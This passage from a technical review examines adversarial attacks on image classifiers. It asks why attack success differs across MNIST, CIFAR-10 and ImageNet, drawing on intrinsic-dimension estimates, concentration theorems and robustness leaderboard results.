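Evaluations would take much less compute if one attack could match AutoAttack. One approach is to change the loss during a run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) combined cross-entropy with the margin loss or the DLR loss in PGD runs, which lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 and 1.39 points, respectively, compared with the corresponding single-loss runs. Yu and colleagues' rescaled cross-entropy (2025) came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on one CIFAR-10 model.

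Benchaira and Cherif (2026) make a much larger claim in *SA-FGSM*. Their attack runs simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse points with decreasing probability, and then takes one full-size sign step. The fastest version uses 20 annealing steps and one gradient. On a defended CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 8/255, it succeeded on 85.8% of all images, compared with 35.0% for APGD and 35.1% for 100-step PGD. Benchaira and Cherif conclude that gradient attacks had been stuck in local optima.

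The baselines were weak, because PGD always started at the unperturbed image and the comparison left out the full AutoAttack, but this cannot explain a gap of 50 points. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at the same budget, the full AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 4.1 points more than APGD with cross-entropy.

The algorithm as printed also searches in the wrong direction, because it maximises the negative of the cross-entropy loss and so favours perturbations that make the model more confident in the correct class. The success rate fell from 85.8% with 20 annealing steps to 83.3% with 81, which is hard to reconcile with a search that escapes local optima. Anyone with the saved images could test the result by checking that they stay within the budget and running them through the original model. Without that check, the result is poor evidence that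 gradient attacks miss so many adversarial examples.

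## What makes an image dataset complex

Output-diversified starts and targeted runs strengthened attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but did little on MNIST. A common explanation for such differences is that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are more complex. That word can refer to at least five properties, which need not rise together:

| Property | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 at 224 × 224 |
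| Classes | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Pixel values | mostly near 0 or 1 | across the whole range | across the whole range |
| Estimated intrinsic dimension | 7–13 | 13–26 | 26–43 |
| Spread of each class | unknown, probably narrow | unknown, probably wider | unknown |

### Pixels, classes and contrast

The pixel count determines how many directions an attack can move in, but it is a poor guide to content, since doubling an image's width need not add information. The number of classes depends on how people label the images. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 but a slightly lower estimated intrinsic dimension.

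*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) describes contrast as the difference in luminance between pixels, divided by the average luminance. Contrast matters because the perturbation budget is an absolute amount. Rescaling every pixel value x to 0.25 + 0.5x halves the distance between any two images, so a budget of 8/255 on the rescaled images allows at least as much relative change as a budget of 16/255 on the originals. Pan and Zufelt retrained an MNIST network at half contrast and found almost the same clean accuracy but lower accuracy under attack.

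MNIST has extreme contrast because nearly all its pixels are ink or blank paper. A classifier can therefore round every pixel to 0 or 1 with almost no loss of accuracy. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows that this rounding cancels ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 0.5. CIFAR-10 has no such gap between dark and bright pixels, so many of its values lie close to any threshold, and a small perturbation can push them across.

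Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested how rounding pixel values affects a provable defence. On MNIST images rounded in advance, they proved that at most 3.00% of test images were misclassified or had an adversarial example within the budget, compared with at most 37.70% for the original images using the same method. These are upper limits, so part of the gap may come from looser proofs on the original images. Still, the two versions have the same digits and labels and differ only in their pixel values.

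### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe how its images vary. A set of photographs of one object on a turntable has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though each photograph contains thousands of pixel values, because the turntable's angle determines all of them.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this number from the distances between neighbouring images. If the intrinsic dimension is m, the number of images within a distance r of a given image grows roughly as rᵐ. When m is large, most of the neighbours within any radius lie near its edge, so the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as the tenth nearest. Let Tⱼ be the ℓ2 distance from image x to its j-th nearest neighbour. With k neighbours, the estimate at x is

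m(x) = 1 / [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ], with the sum over j from 1 to k − 1.

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of an image are at distances 8, 9 and 10. The logarithms of 10/8 and 10/9 are 0.223 and 0.105. Their mean is 0.164, and the estimated dimension is the inverse of that mean, about 6. If the distances are 9.5, 9.8 and 10, the mean is 0.036 and the estimate is about 28. For a whole dataset, Pope and colleagues average these means over many images and then invert the result.

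The method assumes that the images lie on a smooth surface and that their density is roughly constant within each small neighbourhood. Nobody knows whether real photographs meet these conditions, so Pope and colleagues tested the method on artificial ones. They used an image generator controlled by 128 numbers, fixed all but ten of them, and obtained estimates close to ten.

Changing k changes the estimates for the real datasets but not their ranking. With 3 neighbours, the estimates are 7 for MNIST, 13 for CIFAR-10 and 26 for ImageNet; with 20, they are 13, 26 and 43. Image size does not explain the ranking. When Pope and colleagues resized images from pairs of classes in each dataset to 32 × 32 in colour, the estimates at one setting of k were 9.8, 15.9 and 19.8. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) similarly reports that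 enlarging ImageNet pictures of dogs and churches from 64 × 64 to 320 × 320 multiplied the pixel count by 25 but raised the estimate only from 20.9 to 22.8.

Whether CIFAR-10 has a higher intrinsic dimension than MNIST depends on the estimator. Haldar and colleagues used two nearest-neighbour methods that ranked CIFAR-10 higher, in agreement with Pope and colleagues. But they also used local principal component analysis, which counts the main directions in which neighbouring images differ, and it gave 38 for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-10.

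### Spread and the theorem on unavoidable adversarial examples

Two classes with the same intrinsic dimension can fill very different amounts of space. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues measure the spread of a class c by U_c, the highest value of its probability density, in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018). Every image is a point in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, where n is the number of pixel values. U_c is 1, its lowest possible value, if the class covers the whole cube evenly, and 100 if it covers 1% of the cube evenly. A low U_c therefore means a widely spread class, which Shafahi and colleagues informally interpret as high complexity.

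Their theorem applies to any classifier that divides the cube into regions, one for each class. Suppose that the region for class c fills at most half of the cube, and draw a random image from that class. For every ε > 0, the probability that the classifier gets the image wrong or that the image has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε is at least

1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The published statement mistakenly has 2πε² in the exponent. The inequality from which Shafahi and colleagues derive it gives πε², and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses the corrected form.

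The proof starts from the fact that everything outside the region for class c fills at least half of the cube. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from high-dimensional geometry, then shows that nearly all of the cube lies within ε of that outside part. The points further away, where an image would be safe, have a total volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Since the density of the class never exceeds U_c, the chance that a random image from the class is safe is at most U_c times this volume.

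The geometry is easiest to see with a classifier that separates bright images from dark ones by their average pixel value. If the images cover the cube evenly, their ℓ2 distance from the boundary has a standard deviation of about 0.29, regardless of the number of pixels. But the cube's diagonal grows as √n, from 28 for MNIST to 388 for ImageNet. In a large image, a perturbation that crosses the boundary is therefore tiny compared with the distance between typical images.

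The factor that multiplies U_c determines when the theorem guarantees anything:

| ℓ2 budget ε | exp(−πε²)/(2πε) | The guarantee is above zero only if U_c is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.145 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 0.0069 | 145 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 million |
| 10 | 6 × 10⁻¹³⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹³⁸ |

At ε = 1, a class with U_c = 1 has a guarantee of 99.3%. (The misprinted exponent would give a factor of about 0.0003 instead of 0.0069.) But U_c can grow with the number of pixels as quickly as a basin's share of the box shrinks. An MNIST-sized class spread evenly over 99% of every pixel's interval has a U_c of about 2,600, which is too high for any guarantee at ε = 1. At ε = 10, the limit on U_c rises to 10¹³⁸, but an ImageNet-sized class spread evenly over 99.7% of each interval still exceeds it.

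When the data are evenly spread, having more classes raises the minimum share of images open to attack, because each class's region is smaller and its points are closer to the edge. Ding and colleagues calculate that with ε = 0.5, a perfect classifier would be open to attack on at least 79% of images with two equal classes, 94% with ten, and more than 99% with 1,000.

For ℓ∞ budgets, which most of the experiments above used, the theorem is much weaker. The formula is the same, but ε is now the change to a single pixel. At 8/255, the factor is about 5, so the theorem guarantees nothing even for U_c = 1. Vulnerability then depends on the task. Ding and colleagues compare two labelling rules on the same evenly spread data, with the same number of pixels and classes. If one pixel determines the label, the best classifier is vulnerable on a share 2ε of images, or 6% at 8/255. If the average brightness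 determines it, the share is at least 91% for images of CIFAR-10's size.

### Enlarging MNIST

Shafahi and colleagues showed that U_c can change as images grow. If it didn't, the theorem would imply that large images are far more vulnerable to a given average change per pixel. In their demonstration, they enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the pixel count by b² and the ℓ2 distance between any two images by b.

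They proved that the limits on robustness scale in the same way. If every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable to perturbations of length ε with at least some probability, every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable to perturbations of length bε with at least that probability, and vice versa. The proof converts a classifier for one size of digit into a classifier for the other. A classifier for small digits can handle large ones if it first averages each block. Averaging shrinks a perturbation of length bε to at most ε, so the large images are no easier to attack. In the other direction, a classifier for large digits can handle small ones by enlarging them first. In the density bound, the rise in U_c exactly cancels the effect of the longer perturbation.

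With ordinary training, however, networks for enlarged digits were far more vulnerable than those for the originals. Since the theorem rules out the data as the cause, Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to training. After adversarial training, the curves of attack success against ℓ2 budget roughly followed the theorem, doubling in width each time the image side doubled, from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 to 112 × 112.

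Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56 × 56 MNIST with CIFAR-10. The two have almost the same number of values per image (3,136 and 3,072) and ten classes each, but the CIFAR-10 classifier was much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Pixel count and number of classes therefore cannot explain the difference. They attribute it at least partly to a lower U_c, because neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated in CIFAR-10. However, they did not measure U_c, and the datasets also differ in contrast and in how far apart their classes are, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence against pixel count.

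### How concentrated real images are

The main objection to the density bound is that U_c is unknown for real images and may be enormous. If the images of a class lie exactly on a surface of lower dimension, they have zero volume and U_c is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to every pixel gives the class a positive volume. That makes U_c finite, but not necessarily small enough for a useful guarantee.

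Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of real classes by fitting a box around each class in sets of vegetable seed photographs, food photographs and AI-generated pictures. They aligned each box with the main directions in which the class's images vary. They define λ = −(log V)/n, where V is the volume of the box, so U_c is at least exp(λn). For the seeds, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels, which puts U_c above 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and 2.91 at 96 × 96.

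With such densities, the bound becomes informative only if the mean squared change per pixel exceeds roughly λ/π, which is 0.25 for the small seed images and enough to turn any image into uniform grey. The attacks in the study needed changes of about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. The volume estimates are rough, because most of the images in each class were rotated, cropped or otherwise altered copies that the researchers made to have enough data, but only an extraordinarily large error would make the bound informative for these attacks.

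Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. This condition isn't sufficient, since two classes could be concentrated in the same place. If each class is concentrated in its own set and the sets are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists. It assigns each class its set and a margin of width ε around it. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to train such a classifier, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check the separation condition on real images.

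Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues estimated the limits from data in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). They assumed that a classifier misclassifies a given share of clean images, then looked for the smallest number of other images that could lie within ε of those errors. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found possible error regions with far fewer images nearby than the best defended models of the time had. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) reports a similarly large gap for MNIST and ImageNet, using image generators in place of the real data. Concentration alone therefore does not explain why those models were vulnerable.

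### The case for input dimension

Another explanation is that the networks themselves cause the vulnerability. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) argues that vulnerability grows with √d, where d is the number of inputs. As with a linear classifier, a small ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε has an effect of about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives with respect to the inputs. Networks usually start training with weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps the signal at a constant strength from layer to layer. The derivatives then also have a typical size of 1/√d, so the absolute values of all d derivatives add up to about √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth proportional to d because they did not account for the weights shrinking as d increases.

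The proof covers networks before training, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to up to 256 × 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on size, but the sum of the derivatives and the vulnerability both grew with √d. Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence until it disappeared. As in the enlarged-MNIST experiment, copying pixels made networks with ordinary training more vulnerable, although equally robust classifiers are possible at every size.

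Real high-resolution photographs contain detail that copying pixels cannot add, so the theorem about enlarged digits does not cover them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore started from large images and shrank them. At each size, they trained 16 models, including defended ones, and selected the most robust. As image size increased from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the selected model on 90% of correctly classified images fell by a factor of about six for food images and more than twenty for AI-generated pictures.

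Large images were easier to attack for a given change per pixel, but not for a given total ℓ2 length. Because the number of pixel values rose 39-fold, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation increased by a factor of about 2.6 for food and 1.3 for the AI-generated pictures. Simple enlargement would have increased it by a factor of 6.25. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks are responsible.

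In two other experiments, networks did worse on shrunken images than on the originals. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness better on the original images, so extra detail can help a defended network. Pan and Zufelt tested CIFAR-100 without a defence and found that the original 32 × 32 images were more robust than both smaller and larger versions. They suggest that shrinking removed features the network needed.

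### The dimension gap

Haldar and colleagues attribute vulnerability to the gap between the pixel count and the intrinsic dimension. They distinguish on-manifold perturbations, which follow the ways the data vary, from off-manifold perturbations, which leave the data's surface. Changing the shape of a 5 until it looks like a 3 is on-manifold, while adding faint noise to the background is off-manifold. People ignore the noise, but a network with ordinary training may not, because it learns little from the training images about how to respond to it.

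Haldar and colleagues model the images as clusters, each with a small random offset in the directions that carry no real information. The network learns to use these offsets as extra clues, which an attack can then manipulate. For a two-layer ReLU network trained to convergence, they prove that the off-manifold ℓ∞ perturbation needed to change the answer shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. The perturbation's ℓ2 length levels off instead, because the attack spreads a similar total over more pixels.

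They tested the idea by adding grey borders to MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide raises the pixel count from 784 to 1,156 and leaves the distances between images unchanged. Networks with ordinary training became more vulnerable as the border widened, and the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool them fell and then levelled off, as predicted. Networks trained on the dog and church pictures were also more vulnerable at higher resolutions.

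The border experiment shows a weakness in the training, since a classifier that cropped the border would be as robust as before. Haldar and colleagues expect adversarial training to close the gap. Adversarial training surrounds each image with perturbed copies in every direction, so the training data no longer lie on a thin surface.

The theory explains differences between datasets less well. Intrinsic dimensions are so small that the gap between them and the pixel count nearly equals the pixel count itself. The gap is about 3,120 for 56 × 56 MNIST and 3,040 for CIFAR-10, which would make MNIST slightly more vulnerable, if anything, but Shafahi and colleagues found CIFAR-10 more vulnerable. In Haldar and colleagues' simulations with a fixed pixel count, a higher intrinsic dimension also made networks more robust, which again would make CIFAR-10 the more robust dataset. However, the clusters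 in their model are well separated, which may not be true of the real classes.

A different line of theory links higher intrinsic dimension to greater vulnerability. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) shows that, in systems that rank images by distance, the relative perturbation needed to change an image's rank shrinks as the intrinsic dimension around it rises. The numerical example above illustrates why, since a much smaller move can reorder neighbours at 9.5, 9.8 and 10 than neighbours at 8, 9 and 10. This result fits the order of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but a neural network's decision boundary need not follow the distances used for ranking.

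### Existence and search

The theorems of Shafahi, Pal, Haldar and their colleagues concern whether adversarial examples exist and do not model an attack. U_c, for instance, depends only on the images. A class could be so widely spread that nearly every image has an adversarial example nearby, and the loss could still have a single peak that every run of PGD reaches. A tightly concentrated class could have few adversarial examples, and poor local maxima could make all of them hard for PGD to reach.

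The experiments are harder to classify because they infer whether adversarial examples exist from whether attacks find them. When Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with enlarged MNIST, they used 20 PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and 100 on MNIST. A longer attack on CIFAR-10 could only have widened the difference, but a better search on MNIST might have narrowed it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues likewise measured the shortest perturbations their attack found, so a search that worked better on large images would give the same result as adversarial examples that lay closer to those images.

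Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' result is partly about search, since the size of the gradient determines how far the loss rises over a short step, but it does not show how many local maxima lie beyond that step. Shafahi and colleagues mention the difficulty of search as one possible way around their theorem. For example, a flat loss surface could keep an attacker from finding adversarial examples that are certain to exist.

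## How attack success differs between image datasets

With enough iterations and no distance limit, gradient attacks fool undefended networks on practically every image in every dataset. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) reports 100% success for both I-FGSM and the Carlini and Wagner attack on 11 networks, four for MNIST, four for CIFAR and three for ImageNet. The Carlini and Wagner attack was given 2,000 iterations on MNIST and 1,000 on the others because MNIST is harder to attack. Since success rates of 100% cannot rank the datasets, studies of undefended networks compare distances, or success rates at very small distance limits. On defended networks, success rates at the usual distance limits differ widely between datasets, but the limits, the networks and the numbers of classes also differ.

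### Distances on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner measured how far their attack had to move 1,000 images from each dataset. For each image, they recorded the distance to the easiest wrong class, to a random one and to the hardest. On ImageNet, they tried only 100 of the 1,000 classes to save time. The attack always reached its target, at these mean distances:

| Measure | Target class | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
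|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | easiest | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| ℓ∞ | random | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| ℓ∞ | hardest | 0.23 | 0.019 | 0.01 |
| ℓ2 | easiest | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| ℓ2 | random | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| ℓ2 | hardest | 2.60 | 0.51 | 2.22 |
| Pixels changed | easiest | 8.5 | 5.9 | 48 |
| Pixels changed | random | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| Pixels changed | hardest | 33 | 24 | 5,200 |

Attacks on MNIST require larger changes than attacks on CIFAR-10 in every row. Whether attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet require larger changes depends on the distance measure. For a random target, attacks on the ImageNet network require less than half the ℓ∞ distance of attacks on the CIFAR-10 network, but almost three times the ℓ2 distance.

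Image size explains this reversal. The ImageNet network takes 268,203 numbers as input, so a perturbation of a given ℓ2 length changes each one much less on average. For a random target, dividing the ℓ2 length by the square root of the number of values gives a root-mean-square change of 0.063 on MNIST, 0.0060 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0019 on ImageNet. For the easiest target, the share of pixels changed also fell, from 1.1% on MNIST to 0.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.05% on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner warn that results for different models are not directly comparable, giving the pixel counts as their example.

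On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner used only images that the network classified correctly, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used the first 1,000 test images. An image that the network already misclassifies needs no change to reach the easiest wrong class, so its distance is zero. If the CIFAR-10 network were 80% accurate, for example, excluding the misclassified images would raise the mean easiest-class distance from 0.17 to 0.21, which is still below ImageNet's 0.32.

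The mean ℓ∞ distance to the easiest class is 43% of the usual budget on MNIST, 29% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on ImageNet. At the usual budget for each dataset, undefended networks fail almost completely.

At smaller budgets, attack success differs between datasets. Pan and Zufelt attacked undefended networks for five datasets with FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, using ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Clean accuracy was 98.39% on MNIST, 91.20% on Fashion-MNIST, 94.77% on CIFAR-10, 74.57% on CIFAR-100 and 70.12% on ImageNet. Under attack, the ImageNet networks kept at most 3.1% accuracy at any of three image sizes. Halving the contrast of the digits lowered the MNIST network's accuracy against FGSM at 16/255 by about 33 points, so its accuracy at full contrast must have been at least that high. However, the networks also differed, with two convolutional layers for MNIST and versions of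 ResNet-18 for CIFAR and ImageNet.

The order of datasets by success rate can change when an attack doesn't use gradients. *Lₚ-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) tested such an attack with 4,000 queries per image. Its success rate was lower on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, as expected, but it was lowest on ImageNet, which the paper attributes to the larger search space. The success rate of an attack with a fixed query limit therefore doesn't reliably indicate how close adversarial examples are to the original images.

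### The same architecture on digits and photographs

In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) used the same network architectures for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They enlarged the MNIST digits to 32 × 32 pixels and copied them into three colour channels to match the format of CIFAR-10 images. They then trained three kinds of network on each dataset: LeNet (a small convolutional network), a fully connected network with one hidden layer, and ResNet-50. They trained 20 pairs of networks of each kind, and both networks in a pair started from the same random weights and used the same training settings.

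The clean accuracies still differed. ResNet-50 reached about 99% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. To correct for this, Kunhardt and colleagues divided the accuracy under attack by the clean accuracy and averaged the result over all budgets from 0 to 0.3. If f(ε) is the accuracy at budget ε, their measure is

R = (1 / (0.3 · f(0))) · ∫ f(ε) dε, with the integral from 0 to 0.3.

A network that loses no accuracy has an R of 1. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% to zero at ε = 0.03 and stays there, R is 0.05. If it falls in a straight line from 99% to zero at ε = 0.3, R is 0.5. Kunhardt and colleagues estimated the integral from FGSM attacks at nine budgets, counting zero. At the end of training, the mean values of R were:

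| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Fully connected | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

The digit networks were far more robust with every architecture. However, R mainly measures robustness to changes larger than any CIFAR-10 benchmark allows, because the usual 8/255 is only about a tenth of the way along the interval of budgets.

Dividing by clean accuracy also sets different floors for the networks. Guessing at random among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, which is an eighth of a clean accuracy of 80% but about a tenth of one of 99%. The higher floor slightly favours the CIFAR-10 networks, so it cannot explain why they did worse.

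The distances that Carlini and Wagner measured suggest that FGSM, a weak attack, missed more adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. For the easiest target on MNIST, FGSM needed a distance of 0.22, 57% more than the 0.14 its iterative version needed. On CIFAR-10, it needed 0.015, 92% more than the iterative version's 0.0078. A stronger attack would therefore probably widen the gap between the datasets.

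To separate the effect of the images from that of the task, Kunhardt and colleagues blended each digit with a photograph in equal parts. They trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. The networks trained on digits were again more robust, with an R of 0.30 against 0.08 for ResNet-50 and 0.15 against 0.02 for the fully connected network. Since both tasks used the same kind of image, the difference must come from what the network has to recognise.

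The digit networks were also less robust on blended images than on plain digits, and Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that the images affect robustness too. They are probably right, but blending also halves the contrast between ink and paper, which alone could explain much of the drop.

### Robust accuracy after adversarial training

In 2017, adversarially trained networks from Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.3 and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each under the strongest PGD attack tested. The CIFAR-10 network was a residual network widened tenfold, a more powerful architecture than the MNIST network, which had two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. The group found that extra capacity helps a network resist attack, so the gap is unlikely to be due to the CIFAR-10 network having less capacity than the MNIST network.

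Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 has since risen from 44.04% for the 2017 network to 65.87% for the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard in late 2020, and 73.71% for the current best. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the current best model on 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The leaderboard has no MNIST track, but the 2017 MNIST network has 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its lead over the best CIFAR-10 network has shrunk from 44 points to 15.

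Bunzel's July 2026 compilation of the leaderboard's results lists a higher CIFAR-10 score of 75.28% for a model built with the method of *MeanSparse* (2024). That score fell to 73.10% when PGD used an approximated gradient. The method modifies a network that has already had adversarial training. Before each activation function, it replaces values close to their training-set average with the average itself. Small variations in that range no longer affect the output, so the derivative there is zero and an ordinary gradient attack loses information.

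The highest leaderboard scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet come from the same method, so they may be too high by a similar amount. With the corrected order for CIFAR-10, the best results under AutoAttack are:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success on correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
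| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | *MeanSparse* | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | *MeanSparse* | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% |

ImageNet networks outside the leaderboard have reached higher robust accuracy. For example, a giant vision transformer trained on a web-scale image collection beat the previous ℓ∞ record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points.

Claims of new records need care, because a masked gradient can distort the comparison between datasets as well as the scores. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, examined a defence with reported robust accuracies of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure would top the leaderboard. They adapted their attacks to the defence's randomness and its combination of several image resolutions, which reduced the accuracies to 11% and 14% and reversed the order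 of the two datasets.

Some successful attacks on CIFAR-10 may not expose a mistake by the model. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that had fooled their best model and estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of all attacked test images. The model fails on about 26% of attacked images, so more than a third of its failures might not be real mistakes. The human study was small, but robust accuracy also levels off near 90% in the scaling laws they fitted to their training runs. If the share of such images differs between datasets, networks with equal robust accuracy on different datasets may make real mistakes at different rates.

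### Equal budgets

The customary budgets, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, hide part of MNIST's advantage. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so the MNIST network's is at least as high at 8/255 as at 0.3, though it cannot exceed the network's clean accuracy of 98.8%. Using the CIFAR-10 budget for both datasets would therefore leave the gap unchanged or widen it.

A common budget larger than 0.3 would have the opposite effect. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) reports that the same MNIST network kept 93.71% accuracy under PGD at 0.3 but only 0.02% at 0.4. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes repeating the adversarial training with budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 to try to make the network withstand larger changes. The training failed at every budget above 0.3, where the changes to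 the digits are plainly visible. The success rate on MNIST therefore depends heavily on whether the budget exceeds 0.3.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy declines more gradually. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives AutoAttack results for one architecture, PreActResNet-18, after adversarial training with ten-step PGD:

| ℓ∞ budget | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
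|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.95% | 33.30% | 22.29% | 11.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.78% | 15.61% | 10.93% | 4.13% |

With perturbations of up to 32/255 (about 0.125), the CIFAR-10 network is little more accurate than guessing, while the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues still classifies most images correctly at more than twice that limit.

The attack succeeds equally often on the best CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models in the leaderboard, but on ImageNet it may change each pixel by only half as much. This smaller budget makes the ImageNet models look more robust by comparison. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 more than halves the CIFAR-10 accuracy in the table above. ImageNet accuracy may not fall at the same rate, but at 8/255 it would almost certainly be lower than CIFAR-10 accuracy.

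Even with equal perturbation budgets, the tasks differ in difficulty because the datasets differ in contrast. When Pan and Zufelt halved the contrast of MNIST, undefended networks lost 7 to 8 points of accuracy even at a budget of 2/255.

Shafahi and colleagues and Kunhardt and colleagues both enlarged digits to match the size of CIFAR-10 photographs, and the digits were still much harder to attack. Within one dataset, the effect of size depends on the defence. Pan and Zufelt found that undefended networks for 14 × 14 digits resisted attack better than those for larger digits, with one exception. When they compressed the images before classification, networks for larger images usually did better at small attack budgets, because compression destroys more of the useful detail in a small image.

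### Clean accuracy, training data and model size

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size and usual perturbation budget, so they are the fairest pair for studying the effect of the number of classes. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists results for PreActResNet-18 trained with a variant of adversarial training that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images. Clean accuracy was 81.11% on CIFAR-10 and 54.10% on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.09% on CIFAR-10 and 25.16% on CIFAR-100.

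Robust accuracy differs by 24.9 points between the two datasets, but the CIFAR-100 network had already misclassified many images before the attack. Among correctly classified images, the attack succeeded on 38.2% for CIFAR-10 and 53.5% for CIFAR-100. If the attack had succeeded at the CIFAR-10 rate on the CIFAR-100 network, that network's robust accuracy would have been 33.4%, so lower clean accuracy would account for 16.7 of the 24.9 points. If the CIFAR-100 rate is applied to the CIFAR-10 network instead, lower clean accuracy accounts for 12.6 points. Either way, at least half of the gap comes from mistakes the CIFAR-100 network makes without any attack.

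Correcting for clean accuracy can bias the comparison, because the images that a network classifies correctly are not a random sample. A weaker classifier tends to get only the easier images right, and these are probably harder to attack. The corrected gap in attack success between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 may therefore be too small.

The datasets also differ in the number of training images per class. CIFAR-100 has 500, CIFAR-10 has 5,000 and ImageNet has about 1,200. ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, yet its best model scores higher, partly because its attack budget is smaller. Bunzel's figures for clean accuracy, which is measured without an attack, show a similar pattern. Defended networks lose 14.0 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture, but only 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The defended networks were trained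 at the customary budgets, so the budgets still affect this comparison indirectly, but it suggests that the number of classes alone does not determine how much clean accuracy a defended network loses.

Model size and training data can matter as much as the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the PreActResNet-18 above is 23.6 points less robust than the leading model, almost the same as the difference between its own CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results. Increasing model size and training data further takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best model and estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, even with unlimited training images of perfect quality. The difference between the best models for two datasets therefore also reflects how much computation researchers have used on each.

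### Many similar classes

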